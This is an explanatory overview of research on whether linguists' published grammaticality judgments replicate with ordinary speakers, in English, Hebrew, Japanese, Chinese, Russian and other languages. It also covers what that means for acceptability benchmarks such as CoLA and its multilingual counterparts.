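| There will arrive a man tomorrow. | acceptable | 3.33 |
| There are a cat and a dog in the yard. | unacceptable | 4.54 |
| October 1st, he came back. | unacceptable | 5.74 |
| I read something yesterday John had recommended. | unacceptable | 6.08 |

The first sentence means that the height difference between John and Mary is greater than the one between Bill and Mary. Readers probably expect it to end after "Mary" and stumble when it goes on. A syntactician who has worked out its structure may still call it grammatical. Juzek and Häussler point out that an unmarked example in a paper can mean either that the sentence sounds fine or that the author's analysis allows it, and that linguists have no separate symbols for the two. Some of the mismatches may therefore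 arise because the linguist reported grammaticality while the participants reported acceptability.

That explanation works less well for the last two sentences, which people found more acceptable than the theory predicts. Neither resembles a known illusion such as the chef sentence with its missing verb. Juzek and Häussler think it more plausible that the "yesterday" sentence is grammatical, which would have consequences for the theory that rules it out.

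Sprouse and colleagues had anticipated a different objection to tests of this kind, namely that authors, like other speakers, may draw the line between good and bad sentences in different places. Juzek and Häussler answer that this would still be a problem, because theorists could not then safely combine judgments from different papers. The same applies to datasets that combine them, such as CoLA.

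### Why 95% and 0.457 don't contradict each other

Juzek and Häussler summarise the match between linguists and participants with a Cohen's kappa of 0.457. Part of the gap between this figure and 95% agreement comes from the difference in scale. Half of their sentences were starred, so chance agreement is one half however the participants answer, and kappa is twice the agreement minus one. On such a set, a kappa of 0.457 corresponds to 73% agreement, and 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

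The 73% agreement is between individual ratings, not averages. Juzek and Häussler computed kappa by counting each rating of 1, 2 or 3 as a rejection and each 5, 6 or 7 as an acceptance, and leaving out the 4s. The other measures of agreement they report with it also imply about 73%. With average ratings, 20 mismatches among 100 would give 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.60.

The studies differ in whether people compared two sentences or judged one, and in whether the researchers scored a whole group's answer or each person's. Their figures are consistent given these differences.

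| | Answer of the whole group | Answer of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences compared | 95% (Sprouse and colleagues), 92% (Mahowald and colleagues) | 85% (Mahowald and colleagues) |
| One sentence judged | about 90% (Sprouse and colleagues), 80–85% (Juzek and Häussler) | 73% (Juzek and Häussler) |

The 90% comes from a secondary analysis in which Sprouse and colleagues ignored the pairs and looked for the threshold that best separated starred from unmarked sentences. That threshold misplaced 27 or 28 of the 285 sentences. Juzek and Häussler fixed their threshold in advance, which partly explains their lower figure.

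Scoring the group's answer raises agreement because a majority counts as complete agreement. If 70% of people choose the sentence that the linguist preferred, the contrast can pass the test even though 30% disagreed with the linguist. The group's answer also hides disagreement over the sentence about the cat and the dog. Its average rating was only slightly above the midpoint and the ratings were widely spread, so many people must have rejected it, as the linguist did.

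Comparing two sentences also raises agreement because the linguist then has to be right only about which one is more acceptable. One article in the second study contrasts "We proved Smith to the authorities to be the thief", published as acceptable, with "We proved to the authorities Smith to be the thief", published as unacceptable. People rated the first significantly higher, as predicted, but they rated both well below their personal averages, so the published judgment that the first is acceptable looks wrong.

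In 32 of the 100 contrasts that Mahowald and colleagues tested, the average ratings of both sentences fell on the same side of the participants' own mean. In 24 of those 32, the difference between the sentences was still significant in the published direction. Using that mean as the cutoff for yes-or-no verdicts would contradict the linguist on one sentence in each of the 32 pairs, or 16% of the 200 sentences. This is in line with what Juzek and Häussler found with different sentences and participants.

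### Is one wrong contrast in twenty too many?

Sprouse and colleagues consider 95% high. Experimental psychologists already tolerate a similar rate of false alarms, since they accept a result as significant if chance would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. Sprouse and colleagues offer this only as a starting point and don't claim that syntacticians should be satisfied with it. But they conclude that switching entirely to formal experiments would change little of what the journal had published.

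Mahowald and colleagues reply that the two 5% figures are not equivalent. In psychology, 5% is the maximum risk of a false positive allowed for a published result, and many results carry far less. Readers can also see how strong each result is. Informal judgments come without that information, so readers know only that about one in twenty will fail. The average article in the sample had 33 English examples, so Mahowald and colleagues calculate 1.64 errors per article.

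They are right about the difference, but their count is probably too high. The 5% error rate applies to contrasts, which take two sentences each, so the 33 example sentences would make about 16 contrasts per article and give 0.8 errors. If errors were spread evenly, somewhat more than half of all articles would contain at least one. This estimate assumes that the rate also holds for judgments about meaning and reference, which neither study tested.

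Whether that is tolerable depends on what the judgments are for. A theory that rests on dozens of contrasts can survive the loss of one or two, and in that sense Phillips was right that there is no crisis. The risk is greater when a theory rests on a single delicate contrast, because readers can't tell from the article whether that contrast is one of the bad ones. Mahowald and colleagues propose a quick check with seven speakers for contrasts on which the author expects everyone to agree. Juzek and Häussler would leave clear cases alone and test the judgments that are doubtful or essential to a theory, which seems a sensible use of effort.

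Views of the evidence have also moved closer together. In their earlier overview, *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks*, Häussler and Juzek wrote that their results cast serious doubt on linguists' introspective judgments. By 2020 they no longer wanted to say that linguists had got it wrong. They recommended using informal judgments to explore ideas and experiments to test them.

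### Do linguists judge differently from other people?

Even when linguists agree with one another, their judgments may differ from those of ordinary speakers, because training or theory might change how a sentence sounds to them. *Naive v. expert intuitions* (Dąbrowska, 2010) compared how linguists and people with no linguistic training judged questions in which the question word belongs to a later clause, such as "What did Mary hope that Bill would buy?" The two groups' judgments differed.

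In *Naive v. expert intuitions*, Dąbrowska gives two possible explanations. Linguists may believe that all sentences with the same structure must be equally grammatical, and adjust their judgments to fit. Or they may have read so many constructed examples, which are very unlike the questions people ordinarily ask, that these now sound normal to them. She concludes that, whichever explanation is right, syntacticians shouldn't test theories on their own intuitions. That follows for the one construction she studied, but the random samples suggest that linguists and ordinary speakers at least prefer the same sentence in most published contrasts.

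In 2009, Culbertson and Gross found no evidence that linguistic expertise makes acceptability judgments more reliable. They were testing the philosopher Michael Devitt's view that linguists' judgments are more reliable because linguists have better theories of language. According to Häussler and Juzek, the 2009 results suggest that familiarity with the task matters more. This could help explain why crowd workers who had practised on 20 of CoLA's labels came close to the linguistics students.

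These findings are compatible, because linguists could be as consistent as other people and still have a different standard for some constructions. Linguists would find such a difference hard to notice. Juzek and Häussler say that colleagues, students and reviewers normally check a judgment on English before it is published, and that later readers object if they don't share it. This checking probably explains much of the 95%, since it removes judgments that only the author shares. But a judgment that most linguists share and most other speakers don't would still be published, and the checking works only if enough of the readers speak the language.

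## Are judgments in other languages as reproducible as those in English?

Most published judgments in other languages are probably about as reproducible as English ones, although fewer people have checked them. Two linguists tested 28 Hebrew and Japanese contrasts that they already doubted, and 17 replicated. When groups of Japanese, Russian and Chinese speakers judge sentences one at a time, they contradict the published judgment on roughly 16–22% of them, compared with 15–20% for English journal examples. Such disagreements carry over into datasets modelled on CoLA.

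### Testing contrasts that looked doubtful

Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, had two worries about the finding that about 95% of published English contrasts replicate. One was that English might be a special case, because far more syntacticians speak it than Hebrew or Japanese. The other was that a random sample contains many contrasts that nobody would dispute, such as "Wallace and Greg like each other" and "Each other like Wallace and Greg" in the English sample. These pairs raise the replication rate without showing whether the subtle contrasts that critics complain about are reliable.

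They therefore used their own judgment as native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese to pick 14 published contrasts in each language that seemed questionable, and added four uncontroversial ones as controls. The questionable contrasts came from journal articles, books and dissertations, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s.

The volunteers were 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers, recruited through Facebook, who had grown up in Israel or Japan with parents who spoke the language. They rated each sentence from 1 to 7. According to the instructions, a sentence was acceptable if it would not sound out of place in a conversation, even if it did not satisfy an official language institution. Everyone rated both sentences of a contrast, with other sentences in between.

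| | Hebrew | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that replicated | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Doubtful contrasts that replicated | 7 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Doubtful contrasts with no significant difference | 5 | 4 |
| Doubtful contrasts significantly reversed | 2 | 0 |

The experiments could usually detect a difference of about half a point, so the failures weren't due only to having too few participants. One of the two reversals was weak enough that chance could have produced it among 28 tests. Linzen and Oseki also tested only one version of each contrast, so different wording might have changed some of the results in either direction.

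### One contrast that held and one that failed

These are some of the contrasts, in word-for-word or close English translation, with the average rating of each sentence.

| Published as acceptable | Published as unacceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| We argued about the return of the territories to the Palestinians. (5.93) | We argued about the return to the Palestinians of the territories. (2.66) | replicated |
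| I saw cow Swiss brown. (6.35) | I saw cow brown Swiss. (6.06) | no significant difference |
| The books disappeared from the library. (6.81) | Disappeared the books from the library. (6.06) | replicated |
| Dan handed the envelope to the supervisor. (6.86) | Dan handed the envelope. (6.74) | no significant difference |
| These are the books that Dan filed them without reading them. (4.29) | These are the books that Dan filed them without reading. (4.97) | reversed |
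| Who bought what why? (2.89) | What did John buy why? (2.24) | replicated |

The last row is Japanese and the others are Hebrew.

The contrast about the territories comes from a 1995 article by Adriana Belletti and Ur Shlonsky. They claim that in Hebrew the thing returned must come before the people who receive it. Speakers strongly agreed, and the difference of 3.27 points was the largest among the 28 doubtful contrasts, so the suspicion was unfounded in this case.

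The cow contrast comes from a 2004 article by Shlonsky, which claims that in Hebrew, where adjectives follow the noun, "Swiss" must stand closer to the noun than "brown". Speakers rated both orders very high, with a gap of 0.29 points between them. Given how much the answers varied, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.6. Even if speakers slightly prefer the first order, it is hard to call the second impossible, since they rated it higher than nine of the 14 Hebrew sentences that linguists had published as acceptable.

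Linzen and Oseki discovered after their experiments that the linguist Tal Siloni had already disputed the cow contrast in a 2001 footnote. Few linguists seem to have noticed the footnote, and a 2006 paper on Welsh cited the contrast without mentioning the dispute.

As in English, some contrasts replicated although one of the two verdicts looks wrong. Speakers rated the "unacceptable" order of the books sentence 6.06 out of 7. Linzen and Oseki doubt that grammar rules out a sentence rated that high, since a slight preference for one word order could come from its frequency or from the context people imagine. In the Japanese example about buying, speakers disliked both sentences. In eight of the 17 contrasts that replicated, the average ratings of the two sentences fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. Across all 28 doubtful contrasts, 21 of the 56 sentences had an average on the wrong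 side. A dataset that labels each sentence acceptable or unacceptable would therefore contain many disputable labels even if it included only the contrasts that replicated.

### Why 11 failures in 28 is not an error rate

Linzen and Oseki selected these contrasts because they looked wrong, so the share that failed can't be applied to the Hebrew or Japanese literature as a whole. They tested only three contrasts from one source that has more than a hundred Hebrew examples. They estimate that the articles contained dozens of unquestioned contrasts for each questionable one, and they stress that their results don't indicate a crisis in Hebrew or Japanese linguistics.

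The overall failure rate could be far below 39%. Suppose one contrast in 25 looks doubtful to a native linguist, 39% of the doubtful ones fail, and all the others hold. Then fewer than 2% of all contrasts would fail, which is below the English rate. The real figure is probably higher, because some wrong judgments don't look doubtful. We can't estimate how many from the eight controls, because Linzen and Oseki chose them as obvious cases.

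Linzen and Oseki also tried to compare their results directly with the English ones, and their two comparisons gave opposite answers. In the English sample from *Linguistic Inquiry*, authors had put a question mark on 13 of the sentences, presumably because they expected some readers to object. Only one of those 13 contrasts failed, which suggests that even delicate English judgments are more reliable than Hebrew and Japanese ones. They then looked at the 20 English contrasts with the smallest measured differences. In the rating task, five of these went in the wrong direction and six more were not significant, which is worse than the Hebrew and Japanese results.

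Neither comparison is fair. An author who adds a question mark to a sentence has already admitted doubt about it, whereas Linzen and Oseki looked for doubtful contrasts that other authors had presented with confidence. Contrasts selected because people barely distinguished them will also include many failures in any language. Linzen and Oseki accept that their results are consistent with English judgments being more reliable but don't prove it.

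Their claim that linguists can find bad judgments without testing everything is better supported. The contrasts they doubted failed to replicate about three times as often as randomly chosen English contrasts do in a rating task. But most of them did replicate, so one linguist's suspicion justifies running an experiment but not discarding the judgment.

### Who objects to a wrong judgment?

Linzen and Oseki favour the explanation that fewer people can challenge a doubtful judgment in Hebrew or Japanese. A conference audience may include no Hebrew speakers, and a general journal may not find reviewers who know both the theory and the language. After publication, linguists who don't speak the language cite the judgment on trust, as happened with the brown cow example.

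The Japanese data suggest that reviewers may affect whether published judgments are reliable. Four of the doubtful contrasts came from journals that specialise in East Asian or Japanese linguistics, where reviewers are more likely to be native speakers, and all four replicated. The four that failed came from books or general journals. Linzen and Oseki rightly call this evidence anecdotal. Ten of the 14 contrasts replicated, so four picked at random would all have replicated about one time in five.

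If the explanation is right, judgments should be less reproducible in less studied languages. Linzen and Oseki expect failures to be at least as common in languages with even smaller communities of linguists, and mention Estonian, Maltese and Chichewa as less studied languages. This matters more now that researchers are testing language models in such languages. *M-GATE* (2026), for instance, tests models on grammatical sentences and errors in 30 languages, including Fijian, Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha. Professional linguists wrote its examples to target constructions that English lacks, which English-speaking reviewers are presumably least able to check.

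A published judgment could also fail to replicate because participants spoke different dialects. If half of them spoke a dialect that fits the published claim and the other half a dialect with the opposite preference, their ratings would cancel out. Each person had rated both sentences, so Linzen and Oseki could plot the difference between each person's two ratings. Two opposed dialects would produce a peak on each side of zero. The plots appeared to have only one peak, often at zero, which means that the most common response was to rate both sentences the same.

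This is good evidence against an even split between two dialects. It doesn't rule out a small group who share the author's judgment, because a few people would not form a visible peak. It also doesn't rule out a change between generations. The volunteers answered in the 2010s and were probably at least a generation younger than the original authors, who may have described their own Hebrew or Japanese correctly.

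Results for Chinese are more favourable. Chen, Xu and Xie (2020) had native speakers rate the minimal pairs in a widely used textbook, *The Syntax of Chinese*, and only a handful of pairs remained in doubt. This does not conflict with the results for the doubtful Hebrew and Japanese judgments, because a textbook probably has a larger share of uncontroversial contrasts than a research article. But the Chinese results do make it unlikely that published judgments outside English are unreliable in general.

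### How other languages got their versions of CoLA

Researchers who wanted to test models in other languages first had to find unacceptable sentences. Most collected linguists' examples, as CoLA had. *JCoLA* (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) does this for Japanese, and *Revisiting Acceptability Judgements* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does it for Chinese, in a corpus called CoLAC. ItaCoLA is a similar corpus of Italian. *RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) combines linguists' examples in Russian with sentences that translation and paraphrasing programs produced. *MELA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines the English, Italian, Russian and Chinese corpora and adds sentences in German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic and Icelandic.

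Two recent corpora use other material. *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) takes its French examples from official advice on usage, and *DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to insert errors into ordinary Danish sentences.

The last column of the table gives the share of labels that match the answer of a group of speakers, where a figure exists.

| Corpus | Sentences | Source of the unacceptable sentences | Who decided the label | Match with a group of speakers |
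|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (English) | 10,657 | linguistics publications | the published author | 87% |
| ItaCoLA (Italian) | 9,722 | linguistics publications | the published author | – |
| RuCoLA (Russian), publications | 9,837 | linguistics publications, school exam tasks | the published source | 84% |
| RuCoLA, machine-made | 3,608 | translation and paraphrasing programs | crowd workers, then students | 85% |
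| JCoLA (Japanese), textbooks | 8,649 | textbooks and handbooks | the published author | 79.5% |
| JCoLA, articles | 1,371 | one linguistics journal | the published author, if most speakers agreed | 100%, by construction |
| CoLAC (Chinese) | 7,495 | a textbook, a handbook, 68 articles | the author and, separately, at least five speakers | about 81% with the author |
| MELA (ten languages) | about 48,000 | mostly linguistics books and articles | mostly the published author | – |
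| QFrCoLA (French) | 27,828 | official usage guides | a language authority | – |
| DaLA (Danish) | 3,328 | errors inserted by a program | follows from the inserted error | – |

The data for the six languages that Zhang and colleagues added rely heavily on single books. The Icelandic sentences, for example, all come from one survey of Icelandic syntax. A reader who disagrees with its author about a construction will disagree with every label based on that judgment. Graduate students extracted the examples and the stars that mark unacceptable ones, but Zhang and colleagues report no new judgments from speakers.

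### How far speakers agree with linguists' labels

The Japanese figures are the lowest. Someya and colleagues asked workers on a Japanese online platform to judge 200 sentences from the textbooks and handbooks as acceptable or unacceptable. Individual workers agreed with the labels 75.9% of the time, and their majority verdict agreed 79.5% of the time. Because 83% of the textbook sentences are labeled acceptable, a program that labeled every sentence acceptable would match more labels than the majority verdict did. The workers' MCC was 0.437, compared with 0.664 for the crowd workers who judged CoLA.

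Part of the gap may come from the age of the examples. By the corpus's own counts, about two thirds of the textbook sentences are from works published between 1965 and 1976. Linguists had judged these sentences about half a century before the workers did, and some may now sound dated. The English crowd workers had also practised on 20 of CoLA's labels before they began. The Japanese sample had only 200 sentences, so the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere between about 15% and 26%.

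Sentences from journal articles allow a better comparison. Someya and colleagues collected Japanese sentences from ten years of the *Journal of East Asian Linguistics* and had workers judge all 1,751. The majority judgment contradicted the published one for 380 sentences, or 21.7%. When Juzek and Häussler asked Americans to rate single sentences from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, the mismatch was 15–20%. The tasks differed, and half of the English sentences were starred, compared with far fewer of the Japanese ones. Even so, Japanese judgments look at most slightly less reproducible than English ones.

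In Russian, 16 students of linguistics or philology judged the sentences from publications, and their combined answers disagreed with 16.5% of the labels. Mikhailov and colleagues report that, in the test sentences, the students rejected 80% of those with a syntactic error but only 57% of those with a semantic one, such as a misused negation. Semantic errors make up 40% of the unacceptable sentences from publications, because nearly two thirds of that material comes from books on topics like word meaning and tense. The disagreement in the Russian corpus is therefore partly about what words mean, so comparing its MCC of 0.57 for human judges with CoLA's 0.71 doesn't show how well Russians and Americans know their syntax.

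The students did slightly better on the machine-generated Russian sentences, which crowd workers rather than linguists had labeled. Their answers matched 85% of the labels, with an MCC of 0.67. Mikhailov and colleagues suggest that the nonsense and repetition in many of these sentences made them easier to judge. Some disagreement remained even though the labels came from ordinary speakers.

### Two labels for the same Chinese sentence

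CoLAC is unusual because it includes both the linguist's and the speakers' judgments. At least five speakers rated each sentence for naturalness, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4, and Hu and colleagues converted the average rating into a yes-or-no judgment. In all, 485 people took part.

The two labels conflict in both directions. A sentence meaning "A person is very clever" carries a star from the linguist, but the speakers accepted it. A 2013 article treats a sentence meaning "Zhangsan's face is a bit red", with a doubled adjective, as grammatical, and all six speakers who rated it found it unacceptable. Hu and colleagues do not give an overall rate of conflict. They do report that the labels differ on 15% of the sentences that a trained classifier got right and on 37% of those it got wrong. The classifier's score implies that it was right about 80% of the time, so the labels differ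 on roughly

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 37% ≈ 19%

of the sentences.

Hu and colleagues scored models against the speakers' label. They reason that such a test should measure acceptability, which the speakers' label reflects, whereas the linguist's label reflects grammaticality. This division is too simple, because linguists often star a sentence based on how it sounded to them. But there is some evidence that the speakers' labels are better data. Zhang and colleagues trained the same multilingual model once on each set of Chinese labels. It reached an MCC of 0.527 when trained and tested on the speakers' labels, and 0.366 with the linguists' labels.

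That alone could mean that ordinary speakers' preferences are easier for a model to imitate. But linguists supplied the labels in the other nine languages, and the model trained on Chinese speakers' labels predicted them better than the model trained on Chinese linguists' labels in eight of the nine, doing marginally worse only in French. If the Chinese linguists had simply applied a stricter or more theoretical standard, training on their labels should have made a model better at predicting other linguists' verdicts. The result fits better with the view that one linguist's verdict contains more random error than the average verdict of five or more people.

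Chinese speakers agreed with one another much less in CoLAC than English speakers did in CoLA, when each speaker is compared with a label that the speaker's own rating helped to decide. Hu and colleagues report an average MCC of 0.651 for a single Chinese speaker on this measure. The matching figure for CoLA is 0.852, for one student against the majority of the five students. Hu and colleagues instead compare their result with 0.697 for CoLA, but that figure measures students' agreement with linguists' labels. Differences between the groups may account for some of the gap in agreement, since the English speakers were American doctoral students in linguistics and the Chinese raters were not selected for any training.

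### Does the language matter, or the task?

People agree much more when they compare two sentences built to differ clearly. In *SLING* (2022), a set of constructed Chinese minimal pairs, students from China picked the intended sentence 97% of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.88. In *BLiMP* (2019), a set of English pairs generated from templates, individual English speakers picked the intended sentence 88.6% of the time on average. The choice of sentences, raters and task can easily outweigh any difference between languages, so these figures don't show that Chinese speakers have firmer judgments than English speakers, especially given the CoLAC results.

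*METAL* (2024) comes closer to holding the task constant. It had people rate the acceptability of machine-written texts in ten languages on the same scale from 0 to 2. English ranked fifth in agreement between raters, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73.

| Language | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Russian | 0.97 |
| Turkish | 0.95 |
| French | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 0.92 |
| English | 0.73 |
| Swahili | 0.71 |
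| Hindi | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.68 |
| Arabic | 0.66 |
| Bengali | 0.64 |

These numbers probably depend more on the particular raters and texts than on the languages. Russian and Japanese are near the top of the table, although Russian students and Japanese crowd workers often disagreed with linguists' labels. Machine-written text is also mostly either fluent or clearly broken, whereas linguists' examples tend to be borderline. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that English speakers are unusually consistent.

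### Labels from authorities and from programs

The labels in QFrCoLA record what an institution recommends. Most of the sentences come from an online guide that marks examples as good or bad, published by Quebec's public language agency, the Office québécois de la langue française. The rest come from the Académie française. One sentence labelled unacceptable contains *rencontrer les besoins de l'enfant*, a literal copy of the English "meet the child's needs". The approved wording is *répondre aux besoins*. A guide has little reason to warn against an expression that nobody uses, so many speakers in Quebec may find the rejected sentence natural.

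Beauchemin and Khoury say that the examples in QFrCoLA illustrate norms, not speakers' feelings. They nevertheless argue that the corpus resembles an acceptability test because it is comparably difficult for models. Difficulty is weak evidence for this, since a spelling test in an unfamiliar dialect would be difficult too. When building CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that break only a schoolbook rule, whereas testing such sentences is a large part of QFrCoLA's purpose.

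DaLA has a similar but less obvious problem. Barmina and colleagues used a list of common problems on which Danish language experts give advice, and wrote 14 functions that introduce such errors into real sentences. One function confuses the verbs *ligge* (lie) and *lægge* (lay), and another mixes up word endings that differ by an "r". They automatically labeled the altered sentences "unacceptable" and checked by hand and by program that the errors had taken effect. But they chose these errors because native speakers often make them, and a Dane who writes *lægge* for *ligge* may also read it without noticing the error. Sentences that break the official rules may therefore still be acceptable to Danes.

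An earlier dataset for Danish and other Scandinavian languages, ScaLA, avoids this problem by deleting a word or swapping two words in a sentence. These errors are usually obvious to a speaker and also easier for a program to detect. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on ScaLA averaged an MCC of 0.79 on that dataset, whereas one trained on linguists' examples in MELA averaged 0.45 on MELA. The classifiers had different amounts of training text in each language, so the exact gap means little.

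Learners' essays are another source of unacceptable sentences. According to Barmina and colleagues, the Norwegian corpus NoCoLA and the Swedish corpus DaLAJ both use learners' errors. Native speakers are likely to notice many of these, but the errors cover what learners find hard rather than what linguists disagree about.

### What happens when disputed sentences are deleted

After workers judged the 1,751 Japanese sentences from journal articles, Someya and colleagues removed the 380 on which the majority disagreed with the label. The majority therefore agrees with the label on 100% of the remaining 1,371 sentences, but this figure doesn't show that Japanese judgments are reproducible.

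Deletion also raises the individual score. Single workers agree with 85.4% of the remaining labels, compared with 75.9% for the textbook sentences. It would be odd if ordinary speakers agreed with linguists more on intricate research examples than on textbook ones. On the 380 deleted sentences, at most half of the workers' verdicts can have matched the label, since the majority went the other way. Individual agreement before the deletion was therefore at most

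(0.854 × 1,371 + 0.5 × 380) / 1,751 ≈ 78%

and may have been as low as 67%. The research examples were probably no easier than the textbook ones.

This deletion affects how the models compare with the workers. On the textbook sentences, three of the nine models that Someya and colleagues tested had a higher MCC than the average individual worker, and one beat the majority. On the article sentences, no model matched the workers. Someya and colleagues suggest that the models may not have captured the complex constructions that theoretical linguists study. That may be true, but the deletion gave the workers a perfect majority score on the article sentences, while their majority score on the textbook sentences was 0.437. Without the deletion, the workers would have scored lower on the article sentences. If Someya and colleagues had also applied it to the textbook sentences, the workers would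 have scored higher there, and the models might not have beaten them.

The models also learned from uncleaned labels. If speakers reject about a fifth of the textbook labels, as the sample suggests, about 1,400 of the 6,919 training sentences have labels that most speakers would dispute. A model that learned those labels would lose points on the cleaned article sentences.

Some of the 380 labels are surely mistakes, and deleting those sentences keeps a model from losing points for disagreeing with a mistake. But deletion also removes sentences that only some speakers accept, and sentences that the grammar allows but people find hard to process. Sentences of the last kind are grammatical but can seem unacceptable, so a benchmark without them can't show whether a model follows the grammar or people's reactions. With a small group of judges, a few sentences will also pass or fail by luck, and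 a new group would not reproduce the 100%.

Other datasets have used the same method to different extents. BLiMP dropped two of 69 sentence types after checking them with speakers, which can't have changed much. For the first release of its Tamil pairs, *BHASA* (2023), a set of tests for languages of South-East Asia, kept only the categories in which all three raters agreed on every sentence. The reported agreement is therefore again 100%, and it doesn't measure how often Tamil speakers disagree.

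Keeping the disputed sentences along with both verdicts, as CoLAC does, avoids most of these problems. Researchers who want only clear cases can still leave them out of a score, and can report how the score changes when they are included.

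## When two native speakers disagree, is it noise or a difference in grammar?

A disagreement can be either, and one answer from each speaker isn't enough to tell which. People lose concentration, use the rating scale differently or react to a particular word, and most of this variation disappears when researchers ask again or average over more sentences. But Korean speakers who disagree about what certain negative sentences mean still disagree a month later, and some dialects of English allow sentences that others don't.

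### Where disagreement comes from

Suppose Ann rates a sentence 6 out of 7 and Ben rates it 3. Ben may have misread it. If he gives it a 6 on another day, the 3 was probably a momentary error.

Ben may also be sparing with high ratings. If Ann gives three sentences 3, 5 and 7 and Ben gives them 2, 3 and 4, their z-scores are the same (−1, 0 and 1), so they agree completely on how the sentences compare. Juzek and Häussler point out that such differences in how people use the scale may matter more when a linguist consults only a few people. But if Ann's grammar really allows more sentences than Ben's, z-scores remove part of that difference too. They are also of little use for a single yes-or-no verdict, where the best a researcher can do is compare how often each person says yes to the same large set of sentences.

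The wording of a sentence can also mislead people. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, tested a published contrast in which "There are leaves burnt" should be better than "There are leaves green". People who saw the two sentences together preferred "green" both times they were tested, perhaps because they associate leaves with that colour. When people judged the sentences separately, they favoured "burnt". Retesting alone would therefore not have exposed the problem, but testing the contrast with other words probably would have, since few other pairs contain such a strong association.

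If Ben's rating is still lower after a retest, standardising and a change of wording, he and Ann probably differ in a stable way. That doesn't prove a difference in grammar, because Ben may have a stable habit of reading the question more strictly. If the answers of many speakers form two separate clusters, Ben probably belongs to a group rather than being an unusual individual.

### When the average difference is zero

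Suppose 100 people rate sentences A and B. Half prefer A by 3 points and half prefer B by 3 points, so the average difference is

(50 × 3 + 50 × (−3)) / 100 = 0

The average would also be zero if nobody had a preference, and a forced choice would split evenly in both cases. If a researcher reports only "no significant difference", the speakers could be indifferent or split into two groups with strong opposite views.

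The spread of the answers helps distinguish a divided group from one in which nobody has a preference. Suppose momentary errors alone give each person's difference a standard deviation of 1. If nobody has a preference, the whole group's standard deviation is also 1. In the divided group, preferences and errors together give a variance of 3² + 1² = 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2. But people without preferences could produce the same spread by answering erratically, and only testing the same people again can distinguish the two cases. The expected correlation between the two tests is the share of the variance that comes from stable preferences, which is 9/10 in the divided group.

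| Group | Average difference | Standard deviation | Correlation with retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences, small errors | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| No preferences, large errors | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Half prefer A by 3, half prefer B by 3, small errors | 0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |

A plot of the divided group's answers would have two clear peaks, but smaller preferences would be harder to see. If errors follow a bell curve, two equal groups produce two peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. With preferences of half a point in each direction and the same errors, the plot would have a single peak at zero, although a retest would give a correlation of 0.2. The single peaks in the Hebrew and Japanese data are therefore better evidence against strong opposed preferences than against weak ones.

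### How much changes on a second test

Langsford and colleagues measured how much English acceptability judgments change when the same people repeat them and when different people make them. They took one pair of sentences for each of the 150 contrasts that Sprouse and colleagues had drawn from *Linguistic Inquiry*. One group of 135 people rated sentences on a five-point scale and chose the more acceptable of two sentences that the researchers had paired at random. Another 135 did magnitude estimation and chose the more acceptable sentence of each published pair. In both choice tasks, participants could also call the sentences equally acceptable.

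After the first round, participants spent a few minutes looking for small differences between flashing pictures, which was meant to interfere with their memory. Then they judged the same sentences again. New groups of 127 and 137 people did the tasks once.

For each pair, the researchers recorded whether people significantly preferred one sentence over the other. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 150, for which this conclusion changed. The Thurstone model in the third row is a statistical method that places all 300 sentences on one scale, using choices between random pairs.

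| Measure | Changed with the same people | Changed with new people | No significant preference in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Choice within published pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Choice between random pairs, Thurstone model | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Choice between random pairs, raw share | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Magnitude estimation, standardised | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, not standardised | 18 | 28 | 44 |

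Every change was between a clear preference and no clear preference. With ratings, the conclusion changed for 7% of the pairs when the same people answered again and for 11% when new people did, so most of the instability did not come from changing the participants. Many of the changes probably involved small differences that were significant on one occasion and just missed significance on the other.

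The last two rows show the effect of differences in how people use the scale. Magnitude estimation lets people choose any positive number, so their ratings can differ widely. Standardising prevented only three changes when the same people answered, but seven when new people did. This would be expected if standardising corrects for people's habits with numbers but not for their momentary errors.

The sentences' average scores were also stable, correlating strongly between the two tests for every measure. The five-point ratings correlated at 0.94 with those Sprouse and colleagues had collected years earlier. New people reproduced the scores significantly less well than the same people did on only two measures, magnitude estimation and the raw choices between random pairs.

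These results suggest that group averages are reproducible, but they provide little evidence about individuals. Each score combines the answers of about 20 people, whose errors partly cancel out. The divided group in the example above would also have a stable average, close to zero both times. Both tests also took place within about half an hour, so some participants may have remembered their answers.

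Individuals look less consistent. Schoenmakers (2025), in *How a Simple Increase in the Number of Items*, reanalysed 52 datasets on island effects in six languages. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word can't easily move out of, such as the if-clause in "What do you worry if the lawyer forgot at the office?" The island effect is the drop in acceptability that remains after subtracting how much the long-distance question and the if-clause each lower acceptability on their own. Most of the experiments gave each person only two sentences of each type, and individual scores were moderately reliable, which conventionally means a reliability between 0.5 and 0.75.

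Schoenmakers recommends six sentences of each type. The reason is that averaging over *k* sentences divides the error variance by *k*:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + error variance / *k*)

If two sentences give a reliability of 0.6, for example, six give about 0.82. A person who shows no island effect after two sentences may therefore have a different grammar or may just have given one odd rating. The checks of CoLA's labels are weaker still because each person judged each sentence only once, so they can't show whether someone who disagreed with a label would disagree again.

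### Korean speakers and the uneaten cookie

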